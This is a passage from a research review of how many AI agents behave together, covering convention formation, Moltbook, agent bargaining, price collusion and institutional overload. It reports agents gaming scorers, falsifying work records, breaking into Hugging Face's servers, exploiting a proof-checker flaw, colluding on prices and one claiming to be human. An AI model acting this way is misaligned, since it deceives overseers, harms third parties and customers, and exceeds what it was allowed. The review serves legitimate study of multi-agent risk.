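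With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one of the ten letters by round 15. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Groups favoured one letter even when individual agents started with no preference. When choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game and 48.7% in their second, neither reliably different from half, but 56.3% in their third. The shift came from how they reacted to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. This bias was enough to tilt the whole group towards M, but testing an agent with an empty memory would miss it.

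Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only one letter, and added agents that always chose the other. Experiments with people had suggested that about 25% of a group must consistently choose the alternative to change everyone else's choice. Among the language models, the share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 running on Llama 3. Some groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

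These agents earned points for matching, but only with one partner at a time. They had no information about the wider group, and nobody told them to create a convention for it. The model's task was to predict what a player would choose next, so the results may partly reflect its predictions of how people behave in such a game.

### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) removed the reward as well. Half the agents start with one meaningless opinion, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". Software picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no memory of earlier turns, and the prompt doesn't ask it to agree with anyone. This repeats until all the agents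 agree or time runs out.

To describe how agents choose, let *m* be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone holds the first opinion. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)]

The researchers call β the majority force. If β is zero, the agent ignores the others and picks at random. The higher β is, the more strongly the agent follows the majority. Suppose 30 agents in a group of 50 hold the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent picks that opinion about 60% of the time, so the majority stays roughly the same size. If β is 3, the agent picks it about 77% of the time, so the majority grows. The formula fitted all ten models in that comparison except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a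 magnet line up.

Complete agreement requires more than a growing majority, because a few agents may keep dissenting. When everyone else agrees, *m* is close to 1 and an agent dissents with probability 1/(e^(2β) + 1). If β is 2, that is 1.8%. A group of 30 would then have about 0.5 dissenters on average and would often have none, but a group of 1,000 would have about 18 and almost never agree completely. The expected number of dissenters falls to about one when

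β ≈ ½ ln *N*

where *N* is the size of the group. This is 1.7 for 30 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. Above this value, groups agree quickly, and a much larger group needs only slightly longer. Below it, the expected time grows exponentially with the size of the group.

Large groups face a second difficulty because β falls in most models as the list of other agents gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement breaks down at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had a high enough β for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested. Models with better scores on a broad multiple-choice exam generally had higher limits. For comparison, anthropologists often put the limit for informal human groups at 150 to 300 people.

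The largest groups cost a lot to simulate, and the researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents only once. The models are also old now, so the limits are not reliable estimates for current agents. If the trend has continued, current models could agree in much larger groups.

Agreement of this kind is still far from teamwork. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that the results show "a basic ingredient" rather than an ability to do complex tasks together. The agents had no work to divide and nothing to gain or lose, and following the majority did no harm because the choice had no right answer. If 1,000 agents followed the majority about whether a payment was fraudulent, their agreement would add little to the judgement of the few that chose first, much as with the correlated errors described earlier.

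### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Humans may have been behind some of the apparent large-scale coordination on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and begun inventing a secret language. The platform claimed 1.5 million agents, but *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them. One person could register hundreds of agents, and a security flaw let people post as any agent.

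Other studies counted active agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) found about 185,000, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) found 120,811 accounts that had posted during the 40 days to 9 March. Far fewer agents posted regularly without a person prompting them.

| What researchers counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents claimed by the platform | 1.5 million | Li |
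| Active agents | about 185,000 | Garcia and colleagues |
| Accounts that posted in 40 days | 120,811 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Human accounts behind the claimed agents | about 17,000 | Li |
| Accounts with five or more posts in two weeks | 9,838 | Li |
| Those that posted at regular intervals | 1,510 | Li |

The last row relies on a timer in OpenClaw, the software most Moltbook agents ran on, which wakes an agent at set intervals to check the site. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells it to post will make them less even. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores about 0.25. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous. These made up 15.3% of the accounts with enough posts to classify. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which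 Li took as a sign of human influence, and the rest fell in between.

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six themes that had drawn the most attention. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. Crustafarianism, claims of consciousness and promotion of cryptocurrency all began with accounts that posted irregularly. Posts about "my human" followed a suggestion in the platform's instructions. Four accounts, probably under one person's control, wrote about a third of the comments in Li's sample, nearly all on a single day.

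Timing is an imperfect guide, however, because an agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night will post irregularly without any prompting. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts dominated the first six hours after the restart. But elsewhere Li explains a later rise in regular accounts by saying that they didn't need reconnecting. The two explanations can't both be right, so the shutdown is weaker support for the method than it first appears. The percentages are rough, but the evidence that people could post as agents, and often had reasons to, doesn't depend on them.

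Agents that act without being prompted still follow instructions that someone wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. The platform also supplied a checklist file, which each agent downloaded and carried out whenever it woke. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked six changes to the platform's instructions and compared them with what agents did next. Agents mostly ignored instructions that merely encouraged them to upvote good posts, but they started upvoting when it became a step in the checklist. A redesign of the checklist in March halved daily posts.

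Left to these routines, the agents barely conversed. Of those that posted, 91.4% never returned to their own threads, and in 85.6% of conversations no one answered any of the replies. Agents reciprocated attention from other agents 3.3% of the time, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

Some researchers found more social behaviour. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that agents posted more after getting many upvotes and objected when others broke a community's customs. Garcia and colleagues found that activity and popularity were distributed much as they are on human sites. But popularity can follow this pattern even if users have no relationships with each other, because showing popular posts to more readers makes them more popular. The objections are better evidence that agents were responding to one another. Moltbook seems to have had scattered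 reactions of this kind, but few lasting exchanges and hardly any joint projects that clearly began with the agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant each agent to work without contact with the others.

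On 8 July an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave short messages in an internal system that other agents used, and it asked for ideas. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

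The agents tried to get the automated scorer to pass them on tasks they couldn't solve. They soon worked out the secret codes without breaking into the programs, but they assumed the scorer would check a record of their work and reject codes obtained the wrong way. So they tried to falsify those records, replace the programs with easier ones and tamper with the scoring itself. As far as the investigators could tell, this was all unnecessary, because the scorer didn't check the records and the agents could have passed just by submitting the codes.

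Some of this work led agents to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. On 11 July they broke into the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in, and about 700 took part in all. They never found the information. Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped running, probably because something outside the group shut them down. The company locked out the rest on 13 July.

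### Division of labour and sacrifice

The group had no leader at first. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget asked for the founder's notes and started assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. The agents it chose often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work indirectly from this coordinator. Other agents later directed the attack on Hugging Face and gave each participant a specialty.

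Agents also found ways to avoid interfering with one another. An agent could claim a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart, and other agents copied the second version. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began publishing keys for digitally signing their messages. The system often worked badly. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as consent.

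Some experiments could make an agent fail its own task. To learn how the scorer worked, for example, an agent could set up a program to send information to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. The agent would gain nothing from this, and a mistake could make it fail. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers who were close to the end of their budgets. One agent promised to run a risky experiment, writing in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay, but apparently went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

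These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers thought they had little left to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their scores by seeing the secret code too early. The agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer planned a more ambitious test for its final submission, then removed it because it judged the risk of failing too high. Still, some agents gave up large remaining budgets, and the investigators saw little sign of agents using the group's discoveries without contributing.

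Agents generally knew they were doing something their developers hadn't authorised. One summed up its position as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part after recognising that another had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. A few others set limits but kept taking part. When one asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. None of the agents tried to alert a person, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

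### What the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 25 were following an assignment or filling a role in the division of labour, and 21 wanted to help peers. Most agents thus had a selfish reason to join, since the attack might help them pass their own task. But many had no clear idea how it would do that, and hoped to find something useful for everyone.

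OpenAI hadn't told the agents to work together on these tasks, but training may have taught them to. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how training might have produced the behaviour. Agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions, as in prompt injection.

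Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access for outsiders. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and covered just over 90% of activity on the board. They took no payment. But they couldn't run the research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

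The amount of text was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read most of them, though the same model had taken part in the attack. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The number of agents and the main events are fairly reliable, because the message board provides separate evidence. The counts of motives are less reliable, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

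In a separate episode, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. Many of the posts shared answers to web-search tasks. Collusion Wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* revealed the episode in September 2026, and OpenAI has since acknowledged it, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*.

### Cheats and whistleblowers at DeepMind

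Google DeepMind let agents communicate, and they divided over whether to cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, six researchers gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents had a public board, private messages and a library that stored every accepted proof. The researchers told them to collaborate and forbade any attempt to get around the program that checked proofs.

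In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 of the problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the checker and used it to get a false proof accepted. The library automatically published the result, and other agents studied it and copied the method. Within about half an hour, agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated, 9% without hesitation and 5% after first refusing. Another 24% refused and resisted by warning other agents, filing complaints or stopping work. The other 62% didn't notice before the problems ran out.

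The rules of the experiment gave honest agents a reason to start cheating. Once an agent had a proof accepted, nobody else could get credit for that problem, so cheating agents took credit for problems that others were still working on. Some agents saw false proofs accepted and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. One formerly honest agent wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

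The resistance failed because agents had no way to remove a false proof or penalise the agent that submitted it. They could send complaints to what they took to be the organisers, but nobody read these until the run was over. Clark takes this as an argument for giving agents official channels and monitoring them. The Next Web points out that the library that spread the cheating also let other agents discover it. Cheating copied privately would have spread more slowly but been harder to catch.

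### Shared goals, shared weights or the task?

Agents can agree on something without a common goal. In the experiment with 1,000 agents, their only goal was to answer the question, and a tendency to follow the majority was enough for them to agree. A common goal matters more for dividing up work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had different programs to break into, but a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. Moltbook's agents had no comparable shared goal. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that this is the main difference between the two cases, and that agents organise when they have a task worth coordinating around.

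This is plausible, but the cases differ in other ways. Agents on Moltbook ran briefly, worked through a checklist and kept little memory between visits, whereas many of OpenAI's agents ran for days with large budgets. OpenAI's models were probably also more capable than most of those on Moltbook. Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI's agents divided up their work while those on Moltbook barely held a conversation.

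Shared weights could make agents respond alike to the same opportunity. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that misbehaviour that develops during a task may be correlated across instances. The rate at which OpenAI's agents joined the attack fits that warning. But DeepMind's agents also shared their weights, and they split into cheats and whistleblowers. Each had a different mathematical persona and saw different messages, which was apparently enough to lead them to opposite choices.

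A model's weights seem to affect how willing its agents are to cooperate. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), each group of agents ran on a single model, and the agents decided how much to contribute to the group without a manager or messages. Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek agents 64%, Grok agents 16% and Qwen agents 0%. Every Qwen agent was grouped with near-copies of itself, so sharing weights doesn't by itself lead agents to cooperate.

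The task setting is the best-supported explanation for the cheating. Many of OpenAI's agents could not succeed honestly, and DeepMind's honest agents lost problems to agents that cheated. *PROVE* (2026) describes a much simpler case, in which two agents check each other's work. They are told to accept work only after reading a complete log, but the log is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. The experimenters then tell it that it was wrong, because the work was correct. According to *PROVE*, agents can come to work together against a check in this setting too, without any instruction to cheat.

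An impossible task gives an agent a reason to cheat, but it doesn't explain why the agent would spend its budget helping others cheat. *PROVE* reports that OpenAI's own list of causes includes agents adopting goals from one another, reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended) and unauthorised communication. Most likely, the impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat, the message board let them communicate, and training had made them willing to help one another. The evidence for the role of training is the weakest, since it relies on one researcher's remark and on what agents wrote in their reasoning.

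*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) argues that observation alone can't separate such causes, and that researchers should recreate the behaviour and change one condition at a time. For the Hugging Face attack, that could mean running the same model on tasks that are all solvable, or mixing several models on one message board. Researchers could also give the agents a way to report misconduct. Some of OpenAI's agents thought about alerting someone but saw no way to do it, while DeepMind's agents had a complaints channel and used it.

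## What happens when agents bargain and trade for people?

A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have conflicting goals on price, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which worked for one company and could all use the same discovery. When both sides use agents, people spend less time and effort searching and haggling, and the result depends on which agent bargains better and whether each follows the wishes of the person it represents. In experiments, agents have managed ordinary trades on their own. But many took the first offer they received, people with weaker agents got worse prices and mostly didn't notice, and agents setting prices for rival sellers often kept those prices above the competitive level.

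### Searching a market full of agents

Suppose a customer wants a builder who speaks Spanish, vets the crew and can start in March. Few builders put all of this on a website, so the customer phones three of them and picks one. If every builder had an agent, the customer's agent could ask a hundred of them the same questions with little effort.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test how well agents trade for people. In its largest version, 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of 300 businesses. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent could search, message businesses, receive offers and pay. The researchers valued a successful order at twice its average price. If a meal usually costs $20, the right meal is worth $40 to the customer, who gains $22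 by getting it for $18. A customer who pays $18 for the wrong meal loses $18.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the agents received the three best matches for each request. When the agents had to write their own searches, the leading models still did better than a customer who bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, because they learned about seating and music by asking questions.

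Longer lists of search results made the agents do worse. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

One likely reason is that the agents rarely compared offers. Depending on the model and the type of business, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. The 60% came from a test of GPT-4.1, which accepted the third offer 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from a faster agent than from better food.

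A harness could probably reduce this problem by holding all offers for a few minutes and then presenting them together. The models tested are also more than a year old, and the simulation didn't let customers learn from bad experiences. But sellers have a strong incentive to find whatever biases remain. The models most vulnerable to the marketplace's prompt injections, mentioned earlier, also paid more to businesses that advertised fake awards or reviews. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers, without any agreement between them, learned to exploit shopping agents' biases and harmed customers.

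### When one side has a better agent

Haggling lets a seller find out how much each buyer will pay. Suppose a lamp costs a seller $20, and one buyer would pay up to $60 and another up to $35. If the seller opens at $70 and comes down slowly, it might get $55 from the first buyer and $33 from the second. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that the most successful sellers opened far above cost and conceded over several rounds. Buyers did badly when they conceded quickly, because this revealed what they could afford.

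Stronger models usually bargain better. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), they won larger discounts as buyers and gave away less as sellers. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 selling, the gap between the best and worst buyers' average discounts was only 2.6%.

But a more capable model doesn't always get more for its principal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had agents bargain over goods that the buyer could resell. When the possible profit was large, buyers using GPT-5.2 earned less than those using the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, because they agreed to deals that left more for the seller. The split also depended on who could better afford to wait. Buyers got 75.5% of the gains when delay cost them little and cost sellers a lot, but 37.4% when the positions were reversed.

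The best evidence from trades of real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company gave each $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the office chat system without checking back with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

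Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got an average of $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large because the median price was only $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one version of the market, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in another.

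Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Buyers who did so paid no less.

### Did people notice?

Participants rated the deals made by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06.

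A second test was less clear. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. If the model made no difference to their preferences, a result at least this favourable to Opus would occur about 17% of the time. So people may have had a slight sense of which agent did better, but many did not. Anthropic had also shown them the results of all four markets, whereas an ordinary customer who sells a bike through a single agent never finds out what another agent would have got for it.

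This was a small, friendly market of colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic sells both models. Professional sellers might exploit a weak agent much more, which could make the difference between the models easier to notice but also more expensive.

Principals care about more than price. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another agent invented a story about moving house while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog. The interviews had lasted less than ten minutes, so the agents often had to guess what people wanted. Even so, participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

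### An agent behind the counter

A shopkeeper agent has to deal with many customers on behalf of one owner. In the first trial of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money, let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

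A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the better models and tools made the business profitable, but that people could still manipulate the agent and it still made legal errors. The Decoder also suggests that agents without strict guidelines tend to be too friendly to run a business well.

Post-training may partly explain this. Developers train an assistant to help the person it is talking to, who is usually the person it acts for. In a shop, that person is a customer, whose interests partly conflict with the owner's. The generous deals that GPT-5.2 made as a buyer could have a similar cause, though neither study tested this.

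### How sellers can keep prices high without talking

Agents that are too generous to customers cost their principals money. Agents that set prices for competing sellers can instead harm customers by colluding, even if the sellers never communicate. Economists call this tacit collusion.

Suppose two shops sell identical lamps at the same cost. At a high price, the lamps bring in a total profit of $100 a day. Customers buy from the cheaper shop and split evenly if the prices match, so each shop earns $50 a day while both keep the price high. If one shop cuts its price by a cent, it wins every customer and earns almost $100 that day. The other shop then cuts its price too, the price falls to cost, and neither makes a profit from then on.

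Let δ be the value a shop places today on a dollar of profit tomorrow. Keeping the price high is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth $100, so keeping the price high pays if 50/(1 − δ) is at least 100, or δ is at least ½. If δ is 0.9, keeping the price high is worth $500. If δ is 0.4, it is worth only about $83, so the shop does better by undercutting. With *n* shops, each gets only 1/*n* of the shared profit, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.8 for five shops.

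A business that can change its prices every day values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so it could easily meet this condition. It also has to find out quickly when a rival cuts its price. But even if neither shop would gain by undercutting the other, two agents that can't make an agreement may never reach the high price. Researchers have run experiments to see whether they do.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

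Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent received the past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention cooperation or that the competitor was also an AI. The two products differed slightly, so even under normal competition the price would be 1.47, above the cost of 1. A monopolist selling both would charge 1.92.

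The agents charged more than the competitive price with both prompts the researchers tested. One prompt included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and led to total profits close to a monopolist's. The other included a statement that lower prices usually increase sales, and led to an average price of about 1.69.

The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that the agents' written plans influenced their prices. However, the agents don't seem to have weighed today's profit against tomorrow's as the two lamp shops would. When a later version of the second prompt told them to prefer earlier profits, the average price hardly changed.

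The effect also appears in models newer than GPT-4. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was 1.79. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but few reached the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

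In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which conditions make high prices fall. They made agents based on DeepSeek-R1 more or less patient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price compared with the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% higher |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% higher |
| Two impatient | about the same |
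| Two patient, but one with less data on past prices | 7% higher |
| Three patient | 36% higher |
| Four patient | 11% higher |
| Five patient | 3% higher |

Most of this fits the condition for the lamp shops, since impatience and more sellers both make undercutting more attractive, but the rise with three sellers doesn't fit. Keppo and colleagues also found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one made little difference, because the larger one raised prices first and the smaller one followed.

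### When do prices stay low?

Adding sellers doesn't always lower prices, and much depends on which models the sellers use. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets with four sellers and tested a cheap model from each of four companies. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn. With Gemini they captured 72%, and with DeepSeek 24%. With GPT they captured none, but this didn't help customers, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

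Lee also put different models in the same market. Markets that included Gemini tended to have higher prices, because Gemini started with a high price and kept it. But Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took some of its customers. Regulators who looked only for the seller that raised prices would therefore miss the sellers that profited most from the increase.

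The same kind of model can also behave very differently depending on its scaffolding. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which the cheaper of two sellers wins every customer, as with the lamp shops. In one setup, each agent could read all the recent prices, including its rival's, and chose a new price every round. These agents kept prices high, and customers got only 15% of the total gains from trade. In the other setup, each agent saw a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices, and revised its pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds. Prices fell close to cost, and customers got 95% of the gains.

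To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, and so did summarising the history. But hiding prices isn't a dependable remedy. In a single run that paired an agent that could see its rival's prices with one that could not, the first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales to charge slightly less. Both prices stayed well above cost.

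AI pricing can also lower prices at first. Agents with the summarised setup earned 71% to 72% of the total profit over 2,000 rounds against four older kinds of learning algorithm, mainly by undercutting them. That gives a seller a reason to adopt such an agent even if it never colludes. The greater concern is that these agents could collude once the seller's rivals adopt them too.

Garra tested three ways to prevent high prices. A warning in the prompt helped but didn't eliminate them. Charging sellers for the expected damages from overpricing brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a competitor that behaved randomly lowered them further. This suggests that changing what sellers can earn works better than warning them.

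All these experiments used simplified markets with a handful of sellers. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace have adopted generative AI for pricing, but Keppo and colleagues think such uses are too recent for public data to show the effects. The closest evidence from real markets comes from the German petrol stations mentioned earlier, which used older pricing software. A study that Lee cites found that in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did.

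### Designing an economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that people should design markets for agents instead of letting them grow unplanned. They call a system in which agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy", and ask how permeable its boundary with the human economy should be. If agents trade with ordinary money, the boundary is very permeable, and a crash among agents could cost people their savings. If they trade with credits that nobody can exchange for money, most of the damage stays inside the sandbox.

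Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every person's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources. For example, an apartment building with five car chargers could give each resident's agent 100 credits a week. A resident with a long drive tomorrow could bid 60 for tonight and have less left for the rest of the week. A richer neighbour couldn't buy every slot with money. Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", in which markets direct agents towards a goal that people have chosen together. Both proposals would need ways to establish who an agent works for and whether it can be trusted.

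But equal budgets wouldn't make people's agents equally good. Everyone in Project Deal started with $100, yet those with Haiku got worse deals than those with Opus. Opus's advantage was about an eighth of the average price, so if the best agents stay expensive, people who can afford them will save money on every trade and may pull further ahead.

Different market rules could reduce this advantage. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, an agent does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to its principal, so skill at haggling doesn't help. The agent would still have to know what its principal wants, and it can get that wrong, as the man with two snowboards found.

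Speed is harder to manage. Agents can make thousands of trades before a person has read about one. Stein warns that this could contribute to bank runs like the one described earlier, although such large-scale risks remain mostly theoretical. A market could slow trading by collecting offers and settling them once an hour, which would also remove the advantage of answering first. But customers who want an immediate answer might move to a market without the delay. An impermeable boundary would also inconvenience customers, because an agent that can spend only special credits can't buy its principal's groceries.

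## What do large numbers of agents do to institutions built for people?

A market can slow down trading when agents make too many offers, but a benefits office, a court or a volunteer software project has usually promised to look at whatever people send. They cope partly because applying, complaining or contributing takes effort, which limits how much they receive. Agents remove much of that effort. This helps people who lacked the time or skill to apply, but it can produce more submissions than the staff can check. The best measurements come from software, where one company kept up by having people check a smaller share of the work.

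### What effort used to do

Suppose a grant form takes six hours to fill in. Few people will spend that long on an application they expect to fail, so the form reduces the number of applications and makes each applicant more likely to qualify. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes academic papers in similar terms. A polished manuscript used to be evidence of months of work, and reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought. Now a single author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a round of reviews.

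But the effort of applying also keeps out some people who qualify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people qualify for the grant and another 1,000 don't. With the six-hour form, 600 qualified and 100 unqualified people apply, so 86% of the 700 applications are valid. If an agent can fill in the form in five minutes, those numbers might rise to 950 and 800. The office then has two and a half times as many applications, and only 54% are valid.

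The extra 350 valid applicants are a benefit. They might be people with two jobs, a disability, or too little education to follow official language. An agent could find the right form for them, explain a letter or remind them of a deadline. If the office treated all the extra applications as spam, it would turn away people the grant is meant for. But separating the valid applications from the rest takes staff time.

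### Why a small rise can cause a long wait

Suppose an office can handle an average of 100 cases a day, and both the arrivals and the time each case takes vary at random. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

*W* = 1/(μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the office can handle per day and λ is the number that arrive. At 90 arrivals a day, a case takes an average of 0.1 days. At 99, it takes one day. A 10% rise in arrivals therefore makes the average wait ten times as long, and the average number of cases in the office rises from 9 to 99. This happens because the office needs spare capacity to recover from busy periods. At 90 arrivals it can clear about ten cases a day from a backlog, but at 99 it can clear only one.

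The backlog grows without limit if more than 100 cases arrive each day. If 110 arrive, it grows by about 10 cases a day, or 3,650 a year.

A modest rise also takes little extra capacity to absorb. With 99 arrivals a day, raising capacity from 100 to 110 cuts the average wait from one day to about 0.09 days. But if agents raised arrivals tenfold, from 90 to 900, the office would need about nine times its present staff. Real queues don't grow forever, because some applicants give up and staff start to hurry. When staff hurry, waiting times may look normal while the decisions get worse, which is harder to measure.

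### More code than people can review

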